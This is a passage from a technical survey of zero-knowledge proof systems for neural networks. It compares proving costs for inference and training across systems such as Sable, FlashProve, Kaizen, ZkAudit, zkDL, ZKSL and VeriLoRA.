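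The throughput counts the tokens the model reads, which can be far more than the tokens it generates. As Solberg points out, a FlashProve proof by default checks a single new token, the most likely one after the 1,024 in the window. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and its proof still passes if a provider cuts a reply short. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stopped. DeepProve also proves whole generated sequences, but for much smaller models, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3.

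Proving with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running Maverick in FP8 on eight H100s, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. According to Song, the baseline is the time taken to read the prompt, so the comparable figure for Sable is the 200 calculated above. But FlashProve's baseline is slow, and a more efficient one would make the overhead higher. Multiplying the proving rate of 111 tokens per second by 72 gives a baseline of about 8,000 tokens per second per GPU, about 13 percent of what an H100 could process at its peak FP8 rate.

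Time per parameter and token avoids this problem. For mixture-of-experts models, the table counts only the parameters each token uses.

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time (s) | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 | 0.69 | No |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 | 6.27 | No |
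| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 | 0.56 | Yes |

Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture of experts, uses 3.3 billion parameters per token, a tenth as many as Qwen2.5-32B. Sable still takes almost as long to prove it, partly because the proof has to cover the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights, whichever experts the tokens use.

### Gains that depend on fixed weights

Both systems prove only inference. Solberg's next steps for Sable are zero knowledge, recursion, a faster verifier and better integer formats, none of which concerns training.

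Committing to Maverick's weights takes FlashProve about 39 minutes, ten times as long as proving a batch of 24 requests. The provider can reuse the commitment for about 16 million requests, so it adds only 0.14 milliseconds to each. In training, the weights change at every step, so the prover would have to commit to them again each time. If a step used roughly 25,000 tokens, as FlashProve's batches do, the commitment would take ten times as long as proving the forward pass. If it used 4 million tokens, proving the forward pass at FlashProve's rate would take ten hours on one GPU, and the commitment would add about 6 percent.

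Sable commits to 83 billion new numbers for 4,096 tokens. Proving a training step would add another 97.5 billion, because each of the 32.5 billion parameters has a new weight and two Adam averages. Many of these added numbers would need more than 31 bits.

Training would also require proofs of things that Sable can check once or leave outside the proof. Sable's soundness depends on every committed weight lying between −127 and 127. Anyone can confirm this for a public model by recomputing the commitment, and Solberg suggests a single range proof per release for a secret one. A trainer who keeps the intermediate weights secret would need this range proof at every step. Solberg also sets many of the scales in advance by running sample text through the finished model. During training, the activations change with the weights and could outgrow these scales, so the trainer would have to adjust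 the scales by a rule that the proof also covers.

In training, mixture-of-experts models would lose part of their advantage. A large batch sends tokens to almost every expert, so each step changes nearly all of Maverick's 400 billion parameters, and the prover would have to commit to them again. The work of proving the matrix products would still depend on the 16 to 17 billion parameters that each token uses.

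### Gains that depend on 8-bit integers

Sable's small field leaves little room for more precision. Solberg found that using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys, which attention compares, would recover 37 percent of the perplexity loss. But the estimated proving time would rise by 30 percent at 4,096 tokens and 68 percent at 16,384. Gradients vary more in size than activations, so they would probably need more bits in many more places.

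The backward pass also lacks the shared scales that make Sable's integer sums exact. In the forward product XW, each sum runs over the activations of one token, which share a scale. The weight gradient Xᵀ·dY sums over different tokens, which have different scales. A stored 3 might represent 0.75 for one token and 6 for another, so adding the integers directly would give a meaningless result. The prover would have to round the activations again, using one scale for all tokens, and prove that this rounding is correct. The other backward product, dY·Wᵀ, has the same problem because it sums across weight columns, which also have different scales.

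The sums also become longer, because a weight gradient has one term for each token in the batch, while a forward sum has one for each input of the layer. With a million tokens, a sum of 8-bit products could reach almost 2³⁴ and wrap around. Sable already splits long sums in attention into blocks of 4,096 terms and rounds each block separately. This would work for gradients too, but each block would add more numbers for the prover to commit to and check.

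Accuracy is harder to predict. Solberg converts a model that someone else trained in floating point, so the model loses accuracy only once, during the conversion. If a developer trained the model in integer arithmetic, the rounding errors from each step would affect the weights used in the next.

Processing one layer at a time should still work in training, but with more recomputation. A layer's gradients come from the layer above, so the prover would have to trace claims about gradients upwards, from the first layer to the last. It would then trace claims about activations back down, as Sable does now. Both passes use each layer's activations, so the prover would have to store them between passes or recompute them.

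## Kaizen and ZkAudit: proving each step of a small image network

The fast inference provers rely on fixed weights, but training changes the weights at every step. Two systems from 2024 proved training steps for small image networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* introduced Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove a step on 16 images and merges all the step proofs into one. ZkAudit takes about five and a half minutes to prove a step on a single image. It keeps the step proofs separate, but an auditor can also use it to get answers to questions about the data and the model.

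### How Kaizen proves one step

Kaizen's main benchmark uses a version of VGG-11 with 10 million parameters. VGG-11 is a convolutional network with eleven layers of weights. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position.

At each step, the trainer commits to the new weights and proves that they came from the old weights by one iteration of gradient descent on a batch from the committed dataset.

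For this, Kaizen uses GKR, a method that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum devised. Like Sable's prover, Kaizen's prover starts with a claim about the output and works backwards through the layers, one sumcheck at a time, until only claims about the inputs remain. It proves those by opening commitments. Peng and colleagues note that many provers for neural networks use this approach because the networks are already divided into layers.

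In a training step, the output is the table of new weights. Apart from rounding, gradient descent computes it by a simple subtraction, which also holds for the corresponding polynomials at any point r:

wₜ₊₁(r) = wₜ(r) − η·dW(r),

where η is the learning rate. A claim about the new weights at r therefore becomes a claim about the old weights, which the prover can open, and a claim about the gradient dW. Sumcheck reduces the claim about dW to claims about the layer's inputs and output gradients, and the prover traces these back through the backward and forward passes until they concern only the old weights, the batch and the helper values for rounding and ReLU.

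The prover still has to commit to 10 million new weights at every step, which is a lot for a batch of only 16 images.

Kaizen also simplifies the training. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, it doesn't implement softmax, so it cannot prove the usual way of training a classifier. It instead trains on the squared difference between outputs and targets. The gradient at the output is then proportional to the unsquared difference, so the proof needs no exponentials. Adding softmax would probably not add much work to the proof, since a step with 16 images and ten classes requires only 160 exponentials.

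### Recursion over the steps

In Kaizen, the proof of each step includes a check of the previous proof, which must end at the weights where the new step begins. The trainer can then discard the previous proof. All the proofs are the same size, so checking the previous one takes no more work later in training than at the start.

The trainer doesn't have to choose the number of steps in advance, because the latest proof always covers the whole run up to that point. They can stop when the error no longer falls.

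The prover also has to express the check of a proof as a computation and prove it, which is difficult. Checking sumcheck messages takes only a few additions and multiplications per round. Checking openings is harder because it involves hashes or elliptic-curve operations, each of which can take hundreds of multiplications or more inside a proof.

Kaizen reduces this work with commitments that the prover can aggregate. For example, if the prover claims that P(r) = 5 and Q(r) = 8, the verifier can pick a random number, say 3, and combine the two claims into the single claim that P(r) + 3Q(r) = 29. If either original claim is false, the combined one is almost certainly false too. The prover can carry a combined claim from step to step instead of proving a separate check of every opening.

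In the first preprint, Kaizen's prover was 43 times as fast as generic recursive proofs and used at most 1/224 as much memory. Kaizen took 22 minutes per step in that version, so the generic approach would have taken almost 16 hours. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) names the generic schemes in this comparison as Fractal, Halo and Nova, which can handle any repeated computation.

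### What 15 minutes per step adds up to

In the final version of the paper, Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify. The first preprint, from February 2024, reported 22 minutes, 1.36 megabytes and 103 milliseconds. The revision cut proving time by about a third but made the proof 20 percent larger and verification 26 percent slower. This is a good trade because the prover repeats its work at every step, while the verifier checks only the last proof.

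At this rate, proving 1,000 steps takes a little over ten days, and proving 100,000 steps takes about two years and ten months. One pass through CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images, takes 3,125 steps at this batch size, which would take 33 days to prove. Networks usually need many such passes. *zkLLMPoT* cites Kaizen's 15 minutes as evidence that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

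Using more machines could shorten the wait, though it wouldn't reduce the total work. The trainer could first run the training without proofs and save the weights after every step, which would take about 4 terabytes of storage for 100,000 steps at four bytes per weight. Different machines could then prove different steps at the same time. The recursive checks would still have to run in order, unless the prover merged the proofs in pairs, then merged the results in pairs, and so on.

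*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025), a later system, proves steps faster for another kind of network, a recurrent network with 12 million parameters. This network reads text one character at a time and passes an internal state from each character to the next. SUMMER takes 70.1 seconds to prove a training step, so proving 100,000 steps would take 81 days. Like Kaizen, it uses sumcheck and recursion, but it uses Merkle trees to combine the commitments and proofs of the steps, and lookup arguments to handle softmax. Its proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to verify.

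SUMMER is about 13 times as fast per step as Kaizen, but the two networks do very different amounts of arithmetic per weight, so they can't be compared by parameter count alone. Proving a step for a network of this size can take less than 15 minutes. zkDL, for instance, proved a step on 16 images in about six seconds for a fully connected network of similar size.

### Why inference proofs for VGG give no clean ratio

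The closest inference benchmark from the same period is *zkCNN* (2021), which takes 88.3 seconds to prove that a VGG-16 network with 15 million parameters produced a given prediction. Its main advance is a sumcheck protocol for convolutions in which the prover's extra work is only proportional to the size of the data. The same kind of protocol is useful in training because, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note, the backward pass of a convolution can also be written as a convolution.

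Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove a training step on 16 images, or about 56 seconds per image. zkCNN takes 88.3 seconds to prove only the forward pass for one image. Kaizen's network is smaller and a batch shares the work on the weights, so its lower time per image doesn't mean that training is easier to prove. The ratio of the two total times, about 10, is not a training multiplier, because the proofs cover different numbers of images.

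A better comparison uses zkCNN's proof of accuracy on 20 images, which also shares this work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that this proof took more than 8 minutes, or at least 24 seconds per image. At that rate, 16 images would take about six and a half minutes, and Kaizen's step takes 2.3 times as long. But on CIFAR-10-sized images, a standard VGG-11 needs about half as many multiplications as VGG-16. Adjusting for this raises the ratio to nearly 5.

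That is within the range estimated for small batches by counting arithmetic and commitments, but it is weak evidence. Kaizen's time includes recursion, which zkCNN doesn't use, and the two teams wrote their provers separately. Inference provers have also improved greatly since 2021. The company Polyhedra lists about 2.2 seconds on a single processor core for a VGG-16 proof on CIFAR-10. Dividing Kaizen's time by that figure would give a ratio of about 400, mostly because the inference prover is newer.

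### ZkAudit's proof system

ZkAudit uses halo2, a general-purpose proof system that doesn't rely on sumcheck. The prover writes the computation into a large grid of numbers and commits to it. The grid's rules can require two cells to be equal, the cells in a row to satisfy an equation, or some cells to match an entry in a lookup table.

In a grid with 20 columns, one row can hold nine inputs, nine weights, the running total from the row before and the new total. The rule for the row is that the new total equals the old one plus the nine products of inputs and weights. A sum of 1,000 products takes 112 rows. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices this way takes a billion multiplications and more than two billion cells, even though the two matrices and their product contain only 3 million numbers. With sumcheck, the prover's work depends mainly on those 3 million numbers.

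In such a grid, the number of cells grows with the number of multiplications, so the training multiplier should be about 3 before the weight update, whatever the batch size. In practice, the multiplier can differ from this because the grid must be at least as long as its lookup tables. A higher scale factor therefore requires a taller grid, even if the computation doesn't fill it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the spare rows to prove several backward passes together.

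ZkAudit's time of 328.3 seconds for one image is for MobileNet v2, a compact network, at a scale factor of 2¹⁵. This is almost six times Kaizen's time per image, but ZkAudit's images are 224 pixels wide, while Kaizen's CIFAR-10 images are 32. ZkAudit was also much faster than earlier grid-like systems. The researchers estimated that pvCNN, an inference prover, would take at least 31,011 seconds for the arithmetic of a step alone.

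| System | What it proves | Network | Examples | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Training step | VGG-11 | 16 images | 15 min | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 130 ms |
| ZkAudit | Training step | MobileNet v2 | 1 image | 328 s | 9 kB per step | 10 ms per step |
| zkCNN | Forward pass | VGG-16 | 1 image | 88 s | 341 kB | 59 ms |

Each ZkAudit proof is much smaller than Kaizen's single proof, but the verifier has to check one for every step. After 13 steps, ZkAudit's proofs take longer to verify than Kaizen's, and after about 180 steps their total size is larger. For 100,000 steps, they would total about 900 megabytes and take 17 minutes to verify. An auditor could manage that easily, so recursion matters more when many people need to check the same model.

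Proving each step separately also gives a cheater more chances, because a single forged step can compromise the whole run. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that millions of steps would reduce the security level by about 25 bits, leaving slightly more than 100 of halo2's 128. The commitments also require a one-time setup. More than 75 parties took part in the existing setup, which is secure if at least one of them was honest.

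The researchers expect that a technique called folding would reduce the proving time by a factor of 10 or more, but they haven't implemented it. The prover would merge the claims about two steps into one claim of the same form, merge the claim about each later step into that one, and prove only the final claim in full.

### What the audits add

In an audit, the trainer runs an agreed function on the committed data and model and publishes the result with a proof. The proof also covers a hash of the weights, which shows that the trainer hasn't substituted another model.

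One of the audits checks whether a film recommender is suppressing an item. The trainer proves the model's scores for a random sample of items, and the sample shows where the item should rank. The number of samples needed is

n = ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²,

where ε is the allowed error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. An error of 1 percentage point and a 10 percent chance of exceeding it give 14,979, the number that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used. This audit cost $10.59. Allowing an error of 5 points reduced the sample to 600 and the cost to 42 cents.

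These prices allow a rough comparison of training and inference within one proof system. Each sampled item cost about 0.07 cents. Proving a training step on one example took 10.49 seconds at a scale factor of 2¹³. At the researchers' server price of $1.286 per hour, that is about 0.37 cents, or about five times as much per example. The ratio would be lower if the audit used less precision, since a training step at 2¹² cost half as much.

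The result is different for image networks, where proving a training step cost hardly more than proving feature extraction. In a copyright audit, the trainer proves that features extracted from each training image differ from those of the copyright owner's work. This cost $108 for 1,020 images, or about 10 cents each. Proving a training step on one image cost about 12 cents at the highest precision tested. The two cases may have used different networks or precisions. The lookup table may also have determined the size of the grid in the audit, in which case proving a forward pass alone could take almost as long as proving a full step.

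The most expensive audit tests how the recommender would have behaved with different inputs or training settings. The trainer has to train a second model and prove both runs, which costs $8,456. For the image networks, a proof of training cost as little as $282, or about nine days on one server, if the customer accepted an accuracy within 1 percentage point of ordinary training. These training costs are estimates, because the researchers ran the training in full but did not generate all the proofs.

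### Re-running the training instead

If a trusted auditor can see everything, proofs may be unnecessary. In a method by Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor repeats the training and checks that the results match exactly. Different GPU models round differently, so the trainer computes in 64-bit precision, rounds each layer's results to 32 bits, and records the direction of rounding where another GPU might round the other way. The auditor uses these records to round the same way. In tests on three types of GPU, the trainer and auditor obtained identical weights for ResNet-50, an image network, and for GPT-2.

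At regular intervals, the trainer also stores a fingerprint of the weights in a Merkle tree. If the auditor's tree differs, the two sides use binary search to find the first interval where they disagree, which takes about 17 rounds for 100,000 fingerprints. A judge then has to repeat only the training in that interval to determine who is right.

Srivastava and colleagues' method took 6 seconds per step to train and audit VGG-11 with 16 images. They reported that this was 220 times as fast as Kaizen, based on the 22 minutes per step in Kaizen's first preprint. Kaizen's final version gives 15 minutes, which reduces the factor to 150. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years with Kaizen and about a week with their method. However, their method's rounding records take up 1.2 megabytes per step, or 120 gigabytes for 100,000 steps, while Kaizen's proof remains at 1.63 megabytes.

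The 6 seconds include the audit and the extra precision, so the factor of 150 is not Kaizen's proof overhead. An ordinary step of this size needs about 15 billion operations, which a modern GPU can finish in about 10 milliseconds or less. Proving the step therefore takes around 90,000 times as long as running it on a GPU, though the ratio would be lower compared with an ordinary processor.

Re-running the training reveals both the data and the finished weights to the auditor. The client also has to trust the auditor, or hire several and hope that at least one is honest. Someone who distrusts all of them has to repeat the training too, while anyone can check Kaizen's proof in a fraction of a second. If the trainer fine-tunes a secret model, only auditors allowed to see its weights can re-run the training.

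## zkDL: proving many layers and steps together on a GPU

zkDL, built by Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, proves all the layers of a group of training steps together on a GPU, after the trainer has run those steps. Kaizen instead builds the proof of each step on the proof of the previous one, and works through the layers within a step in order. For a fully connected network with 10 million parameters, zkDL takes less than a second per step. Kaizen takes 15 minutes per step, about a thousand times as long, for a convolutional network with a similar number of parameters. Most of the difference seems to come from the hardware and how fully the prover uses it.

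### Proving ReLU and its derivative from the same bits

zkReLU is the part of zkDL that proves the activation function, together with the rounding that follows each matrix product. For each output z of a matrix product, the prover commits to a sign bit b, a whole number m made up of the other bits, and a remainder r. These must satisfy

z = s·(m − h·b) + r,

where s is the scale factor and h is half the number of values the format can represent. The activation is then (1 − b)·m.

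For example, with a scale factor of 4 and 4-bit values from −8 to 7, h = 8. If z is 21, then b = 0, m = 5 and r = 1, and the activation is 5. If z is −21, then b = 1, m = 3 and r = −1, because 4·(3 − 8) − 1 = −21, and the activation is 0. In the backward pass, the prover rounds the incoming gradient in the same way and multiplies it by the same (1 − b).

A cheating prover could claim that −21 has b = 0, m = −5 and r = −1. These satisfy the equation but would let a negative value through. The proof must therefore show that m lies between 0 and 7, r lies between −2 and 1, and b is 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues prove that only one combination within such ranges fits each z.

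The range checks use binary digits, as described earlier. With 32-bit values and a scale factor of 2¹⁶, the forward pass needs 48 digits per activation (31 for m, 1 for b and 16 for r). The backward pass needs another 48 (32 for the rounded gradient and 16 for its remainder). For ReLU, a training step therefore needs twice as many digits as a forward pass.

The prover uses random numbers to combine all the conditions into one claim about the product of two long lists, instead of proving each digit separately. The size of the proof grows very slowly with the number of helper values. In tests on two-layer networks, 512 times as many helper values increased it only from 9.4 to 17 kilobytes, although the proving time rose from 0.033 to 25 seconds. A general-purpose sumcheck prover took 12 seconds for the smallest of these networks, and across the networks tested it spent more than 90 percent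 of its time on binary digits.

### Proving layers and steps out of order

A prover that proves one layer at a time, as Kaizen's does, cannot start on layer 7 until the sumcheck for layer 8 has produced a random point. zkDL avoids this wait because proving ReLU already requires the prover to commit to the values before and after each activation. Each layer's inputs and outputs are either committed or follow directly from committed values, so the prover can treat each layer as a separate claim and use the same random point for all of them.

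FAC4DNN, zkDL's way of writing a network as equations, extends this to training steps. Training has to run in order because step 500 starts from the weights that step 499 produced. But once training is over, the trainer has the weights from before and after step 500 and can reproduce every value in between, so it can prove step 500 without waiting for the proof of step 499. The steps remain linked through their shared weight commitments.

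The prover stacks tables of the same shape into one larger table. For 8 layers and 16 steps, it stacks 128 tables, and sumcheck needs only 7 more rounds than it would for a single table. If the layers differ in size, the prover has to pad the smaller ones with zeros. Stacking therefore suits a fully connected network with layers of equal width better than a convolutional network, whose layers usually vary much more in size.

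Proving the training later requires saved weights, but the trainer can reduce storage by saving them only every 16 steps, for example, and rerunning the steps in between. The prover must commit to all the values in a group before it receives the random numbers for the proof. Otherwise, it could choose false values to fit those numbers.

### Less than a second, on average

The main experiment used a network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, batches of 64 images and an A100 GPU.

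| Order of proving | Steps per proof | Seconds per step | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers one after another | 1 | 49 | 49 |
| Layers together | 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Layers and steps together | 4 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Layers and steps together | 16 | 0.84 | 13.4 |
| Layers and steps together | 1,024 | 0.86 | 881 |

The figure of less than a second per step is an average over at least 16 steps proved together. Proving a single step takes 6.2 seconds, and proving four takes only 1.4 seconds longer, so a single step must leave much of the GPU idle. Beyond 16 steps, the time per step stops falling because the GPU's memory is full. Memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps proved together, while the proof grows only with the logarithm of that number. The proof size, commitment size and verification time per step therefore all fall as the number of steps increases.

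With 16 images per batch instead of 64, each step takes almost the same time, 0.83 seconds. This is better evidence that work on the weights takes most of the time than the earlier six-second timings were, because the GPU no longer has idle capacity for the extra images.

At 0.86 seconds per step, proving 100,000 steps takes about a day, compared with almost three years for Kaizen. Proving is still far slower than training. An ordinary training step of this size needs about 4 billion operations, and even if it took a full millisecond, proving it would take more than 800 times as long.

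If each proof covers 1,024 steps, the trainer also ends up with 98 proofs instead of Kaizen's single one. *ZKTorch* (2025), a system for inference, merges proofs in parallel, and a similar method might combine the 98 proofs without Kaizen's step-by-step recursion. The first version of zkDL also assumes a trusted verifier, such as a government, that follows the protocol and reports the result honestly, so anyone who didn't take part has to rely on that report.

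### The conflicting figures for zkDL

Sun and colleagues' first preprint reports less than a minute per step for a network with 200 million parameters. IACR (2023), a cryptography research association, announced the preprint in July 2023. The figure of less than a second for 10 million parameters comes from the revised version of December 2023. Haochen Sun's project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives one minute per update for 10 million parameters.

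The first preprint used two 32-core processors and no GPU. Its largest network had 16 layers and processed 128 images per step. In its smaller tests, the proving time depended mainly on the number of activations. With about 330,000 helper values, proving took 2.8 seconds for a network with 2.1 million weights and 3.9 seconds for one with 33 million, an increase of only 39 percent for sixteen times as many weights. In the revised experiment, by contrast, the number of images hardly affected the proving time.

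A likely explanation is that the earlier timings left out the commitments to the weights. The protocol in the first preprint starts with the verifier already holding these commitments. If so, the 200-million-parameter result is a poor guide to the total time needed to prove a training step for a network of that size.

Sun's project page gives no hardware or settings for its figure of one minute. The figure could be the 49 seconds that zkDL took without combining layers or steps, rounded up, or it could pair the time from the first preprint with the network size from the revised one. The revised experiment is the best guide because it shows how the time changes with the number of steps per proof.

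Sun has since ended the project, partly because cryptographic arithmetic remains much slower than 16-bit floating point. Sun thinks closing this gap would take "revolutionary advancements in cryptography". According to the same page, the lookup argument developed for zkLLM has superseded zkReLU.

### ZKSL: proving layers concurrently during training

Proving after training doesn't work if the participants need to check each other during training. *ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations that hold different data about the same people, such as a bank and an insurer. Each organisation runs the first layers of a shared network on its own data and sends the results to the one that holds the correct answers, such as which borrowers defaulted. That organisation runs the remaining layers and returns gradients. Any of them could send false values, so each proves its own part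 of the computation.

ZKSL uses halo2, like ZkAudit, but gives each layer its own grid. It proves the layers concurrently and checks that the commitment to one layer's output matches the commitment to the next layer's input. Each grid also has a column for committed values such as weights, so the prover doesn't need to compute hashes inside the proof every time the weights change.

On one 32-core processor, with two images per batch, concurrent proving reduced the time per step by 53 percent for LeNet, a small image network with about 60,000 parameters (from 25.3 to 11.9 seconds). The reduction was 25 percent for AlexNet (from 131.6 to 98.1 seconds) and 13 percent for a 1.4-million-parameter version of VGG-11 (from 246.9 to 213.7 seconds). Zheng and colleagues attribute the smaller gains for larger networks to the limited parallel capacity of one machine. Their headline reduction of 73 percent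 is relative to Kaizen, on LeNet with eight images. In that test, the reduction relative to ZKSL's own sequential version was 52 percent.

Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) also split up the proof in *zkComposer*, but for inference. They found that adding processor threads hardly speeds up generating a single proof for a whole model.

ZKSL also lets training continue while the prover works on earlier rounds. If a proof fails, the participants go back to an earlier state. Letting training run one round ahead reduced the time per LeNet round on GPUs from 2.75 to 1.39 seconds, and letting it run two rounds ahead reduced the time to 1.27 seconds. A larger lead would save little more time, because training eventually has to wait for the prover.

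The same experiments measure the training multiplier directly. For LeNet with two images, ZKSL took 8.3 seconds to prove the forward pass, 2.9 seconds for the gradient at the output and 14.4 seconds for the backward pass. The whole step took 3.1 times as long as the forward pass. For ZKML, an inference prover that Zheng and colleagues extended to training, the ratio was 3.2. Both ratios are close to the factor of about 3 expected for grid-based systems. With concurrent layers, the ratio fell to 2.5, because concurrency sped up the backward pass more than the forward pass.

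When two organisations shared the network, the ratios of total proving time were 2.5 for LeNet, 2.0 for VGG-11 and 6.2 for AlexNet. AlexNet's ratio was only 2.3 when the same proofs ran on GPUs, so the 6.2 is probably due to a processor bottleneck rather than the amount of work in the proof.

### Where the factor of a thousand comes from

At the same batch size of 16 images, Kaizen takes about 900 seconds to prove a training step and zkDL takes 0.83 seconds, a ratio of about 1,080. The optimizer probably doesn't explain the gap. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* uses plain gradient descent for Kaizen, and zkDL's published equations contain no running averages like Adam's. Even Adam would account for at most a factor of about 2.

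Sun and colleagues report that zkDL takes 45 seconds to prove a training step with 16 images if it handles the layers one after another, 6.0 seconds if it proves them together, and 0.83 seconds per step if it also combines steps. The two changes make proving 54 times faster overall. Without them, Kaizen would take only about 20 times as long as zkDL.

Kaizen's prover runs on a CPU. ZKSL's proof code ran 9 to 12 times as fast on a server with eight RTX 4090 GPUs as on a CPU, which gives a rough idea of what a GPU adds. If the factor for zkDL were about 10, only a factor of 2 would remain between zkDL and Kaizen. But ZKSL uses a different proof system, and zkDL's test used a single A100. The GPU's advantage also overlaps with the gains from proving layers and steps together, because larger groups help mainly by using more of the GPU's capacity. The factor of 54 would therefore probably be smaller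 on a CPU.

Recursion seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues timed Kaizen on LeNet at 123.9 seconds for two images, 147.8 for four and 183.7 for eight, which is about 10 seconds per image plus a fixed 100 seconds or so. LeNet has so few weights that recursion could account for much of that fixed time. If recursion also took about 100 seconds for the larger network, removing it would reduce Kaizen's 900 seconds by only 11 percent. But a deeper network has a longer proof to check, so recursion could take more time there.

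The effect of the network type is the hardest to quantify. A standard VGG-11 produces about 150,000 activations for a CIFAR-10 image, while zkDL's network produces 8,192 in its hidden layers. The network type would account for a factor of 18 if proving time depended only on activations, but a factor close to 1 if it depended only on weights. Kaizen's time on LeNet rises noticeably with the number of images, which suggests that activations matter there, but zkDL's time hardly changes as images are added.

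| Difference | Estimated factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Combining steps | 7 | Measured in zkDL |
| Combining layers | 7.5 | Measured in zkDL |
| GPU instead of processor | About 10 | Measured in ZKSL |
| No recursion | 1.1 or more | Inferred from Kaizen's times on LeNet |
| Network type | 1 to 18 | Counts of weights and activations |
| Optimizer | About 1 | Published training rules |
| Batch size | 1 | Same batch size compared |

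Multiplying the first four factors gives nearly 600, which leaves a factor of about 2 for the network type and differences in the code. If the network type accounts for much more than that, the GPU and the combined proofs must account for less. Running both provers on the same network and hardware would settle the question.

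## VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning: proving small updates to large language models

Kaizen and zkDL prove training steps for networks with about 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA handles language models with up to 13 billion, but it proves only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. VeriLoRA reports proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step, about twice the time needed to prove the forward pass alone. That ratio is close to the one expected from the arithmetic. The times are less certain, because later measurements with the same code suggest they may cover only one of a model's 32 or 40 layers.

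### What freezing the weights saves

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) replaces a weight matrix W with W + CD, where C has as many rows as W but only r columns, and D has r rows and as many columns as W. The rank r is typically 8 or 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, C and D together hold 65,536 numbers at rank 8, while W holds 16.8 million.

The prover can reuse one commitment to W at every step, but it still has to open that commitment each time because the layer's output depends on W.

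The trainer also doesn't need the gradient of W. The gradients of the small matrices are

dC = Xᵀ·(dY·Dᵀ)

dD = (XC)ᵀ·dY

where X is the layer's input and dY is the gradient of its output. The brackets keep every intermediate result thin. Take the earlier example, in which X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) and dY has rows (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0), and let C be the column (1, 2). Then XC is the column (5, 5), and dD is 5·(0.1, −0.2) + 5·(0.3, 0) = (2, −1). Computing the full gradient of W first and multiplying it by Cᵀ gives the same answer with more work.

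The backward pass still multiplies dY by the frozen weights to compute the gradient for the layer below. A LoRA step therefore takes about 4 operations per weight per token, or twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, compared with 6, or three times, for full fine-tuning.

The trainer keeps Adam's running averages only for C and D. Adding rank-8 matrices to one weight matrix in each of 32 layers requires 4.2 million averages. Training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would require 14 billion.

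These savings lower the ratio of newly committed numbers in training to those in inference. In ordinary training with Adam, the ratio is 2 + 2m/B for a layer of width m and a batch of B tokens. With LoRA of rank r, it is 2 + 4r/B. At a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, LoRA lowers the ratio from 130 to 2.5 for a batch of 64 tokens, and from 6 to 2.02 for 2,048 tokens. With millions of tokens, the ratio is close to 2 with or without LoRA. LoRA therefore helps the prover most when batches are small. It doesn't shrink the forward pass, in which the prover must account for every activation and frozen weight.

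### How VeriLoRA proves a step

VeriLoRA is easy to confuse with *ZKLoRA* (2025), which proves that a finished LoRA module works with a given base model but does not prove how the module was trained.

*VeriLoRA*, by Liao, Wang and colleagues, applies LoRA to one matrix per transformer layer. Each layer starts with attention, which multiplies its input by three weight matrices to obtain queries, keys and values. Softmax turns the products of queries and keys into attention weights, which determine how the layer mixes the values. A small fully connected network with the SwiGLU activation function follows. VeriLoRA trains only additions to the value matrix, using plain gradient descent.

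In the forward pass, the prover uses sumcheck for the matrix products, as zkLLM does, and lookup arguments for the rest. For SwiGLU, it divides each input by a scale factor and proves by lookup that the quotient and the output form a valid pair, that the quotient and remainder reproduce the input, and that the remainder is in range. To check the pairs with a single-column table, the prover multiplies each output by a random number, adds the quotient, and looks up the result in a table that combines the valid pairs in the same way.

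At VeriLoRA's precision, a single lookup table for the exponentials in softmax would need 2⁸⁰ entries, which is far too many. The prover shifts the inputs so that the exponentials add up to 1, then splits each exponent into five digits, looks up the exponential for each digit in a separate table of 65,536 entries, and multiplies the results. For example, e^(−0.37) is e^(−0.3) times e^(−0.07), or 0.741 · 0.932 = 0.691, so two tables of ten entries can replace one of a hundred.

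The backward pass uses the same methods, with another table for the derivative of SwiGLU. Liao and colleagues' equations compute the full gradient of the value matrix before reducing it to the gradients of LoRA's small matrices. This gives up part of LoRA's saving, but the value matrix holds only about 8 percent of a layer's weights in LLaMA-2-7B, so it adds only about 4 percent to the arithmetic.

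More seriously, the published equations do not describe a complete backward pass. They omit the derivative of softmax and the term for the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The gradient of the values doesn't need the softmax derivative, but the gradient for the layer below does, because that layer's output also affects the queries and keys. If the code follows the equations, it proves less than a full backward pass. Adding the softmax derivative would require only products and sums, with no new lookup tables, but it would involve many more values. With 2,048 tokens and 32 attention heads, one set of attention gradients has 134 million entries per layer.

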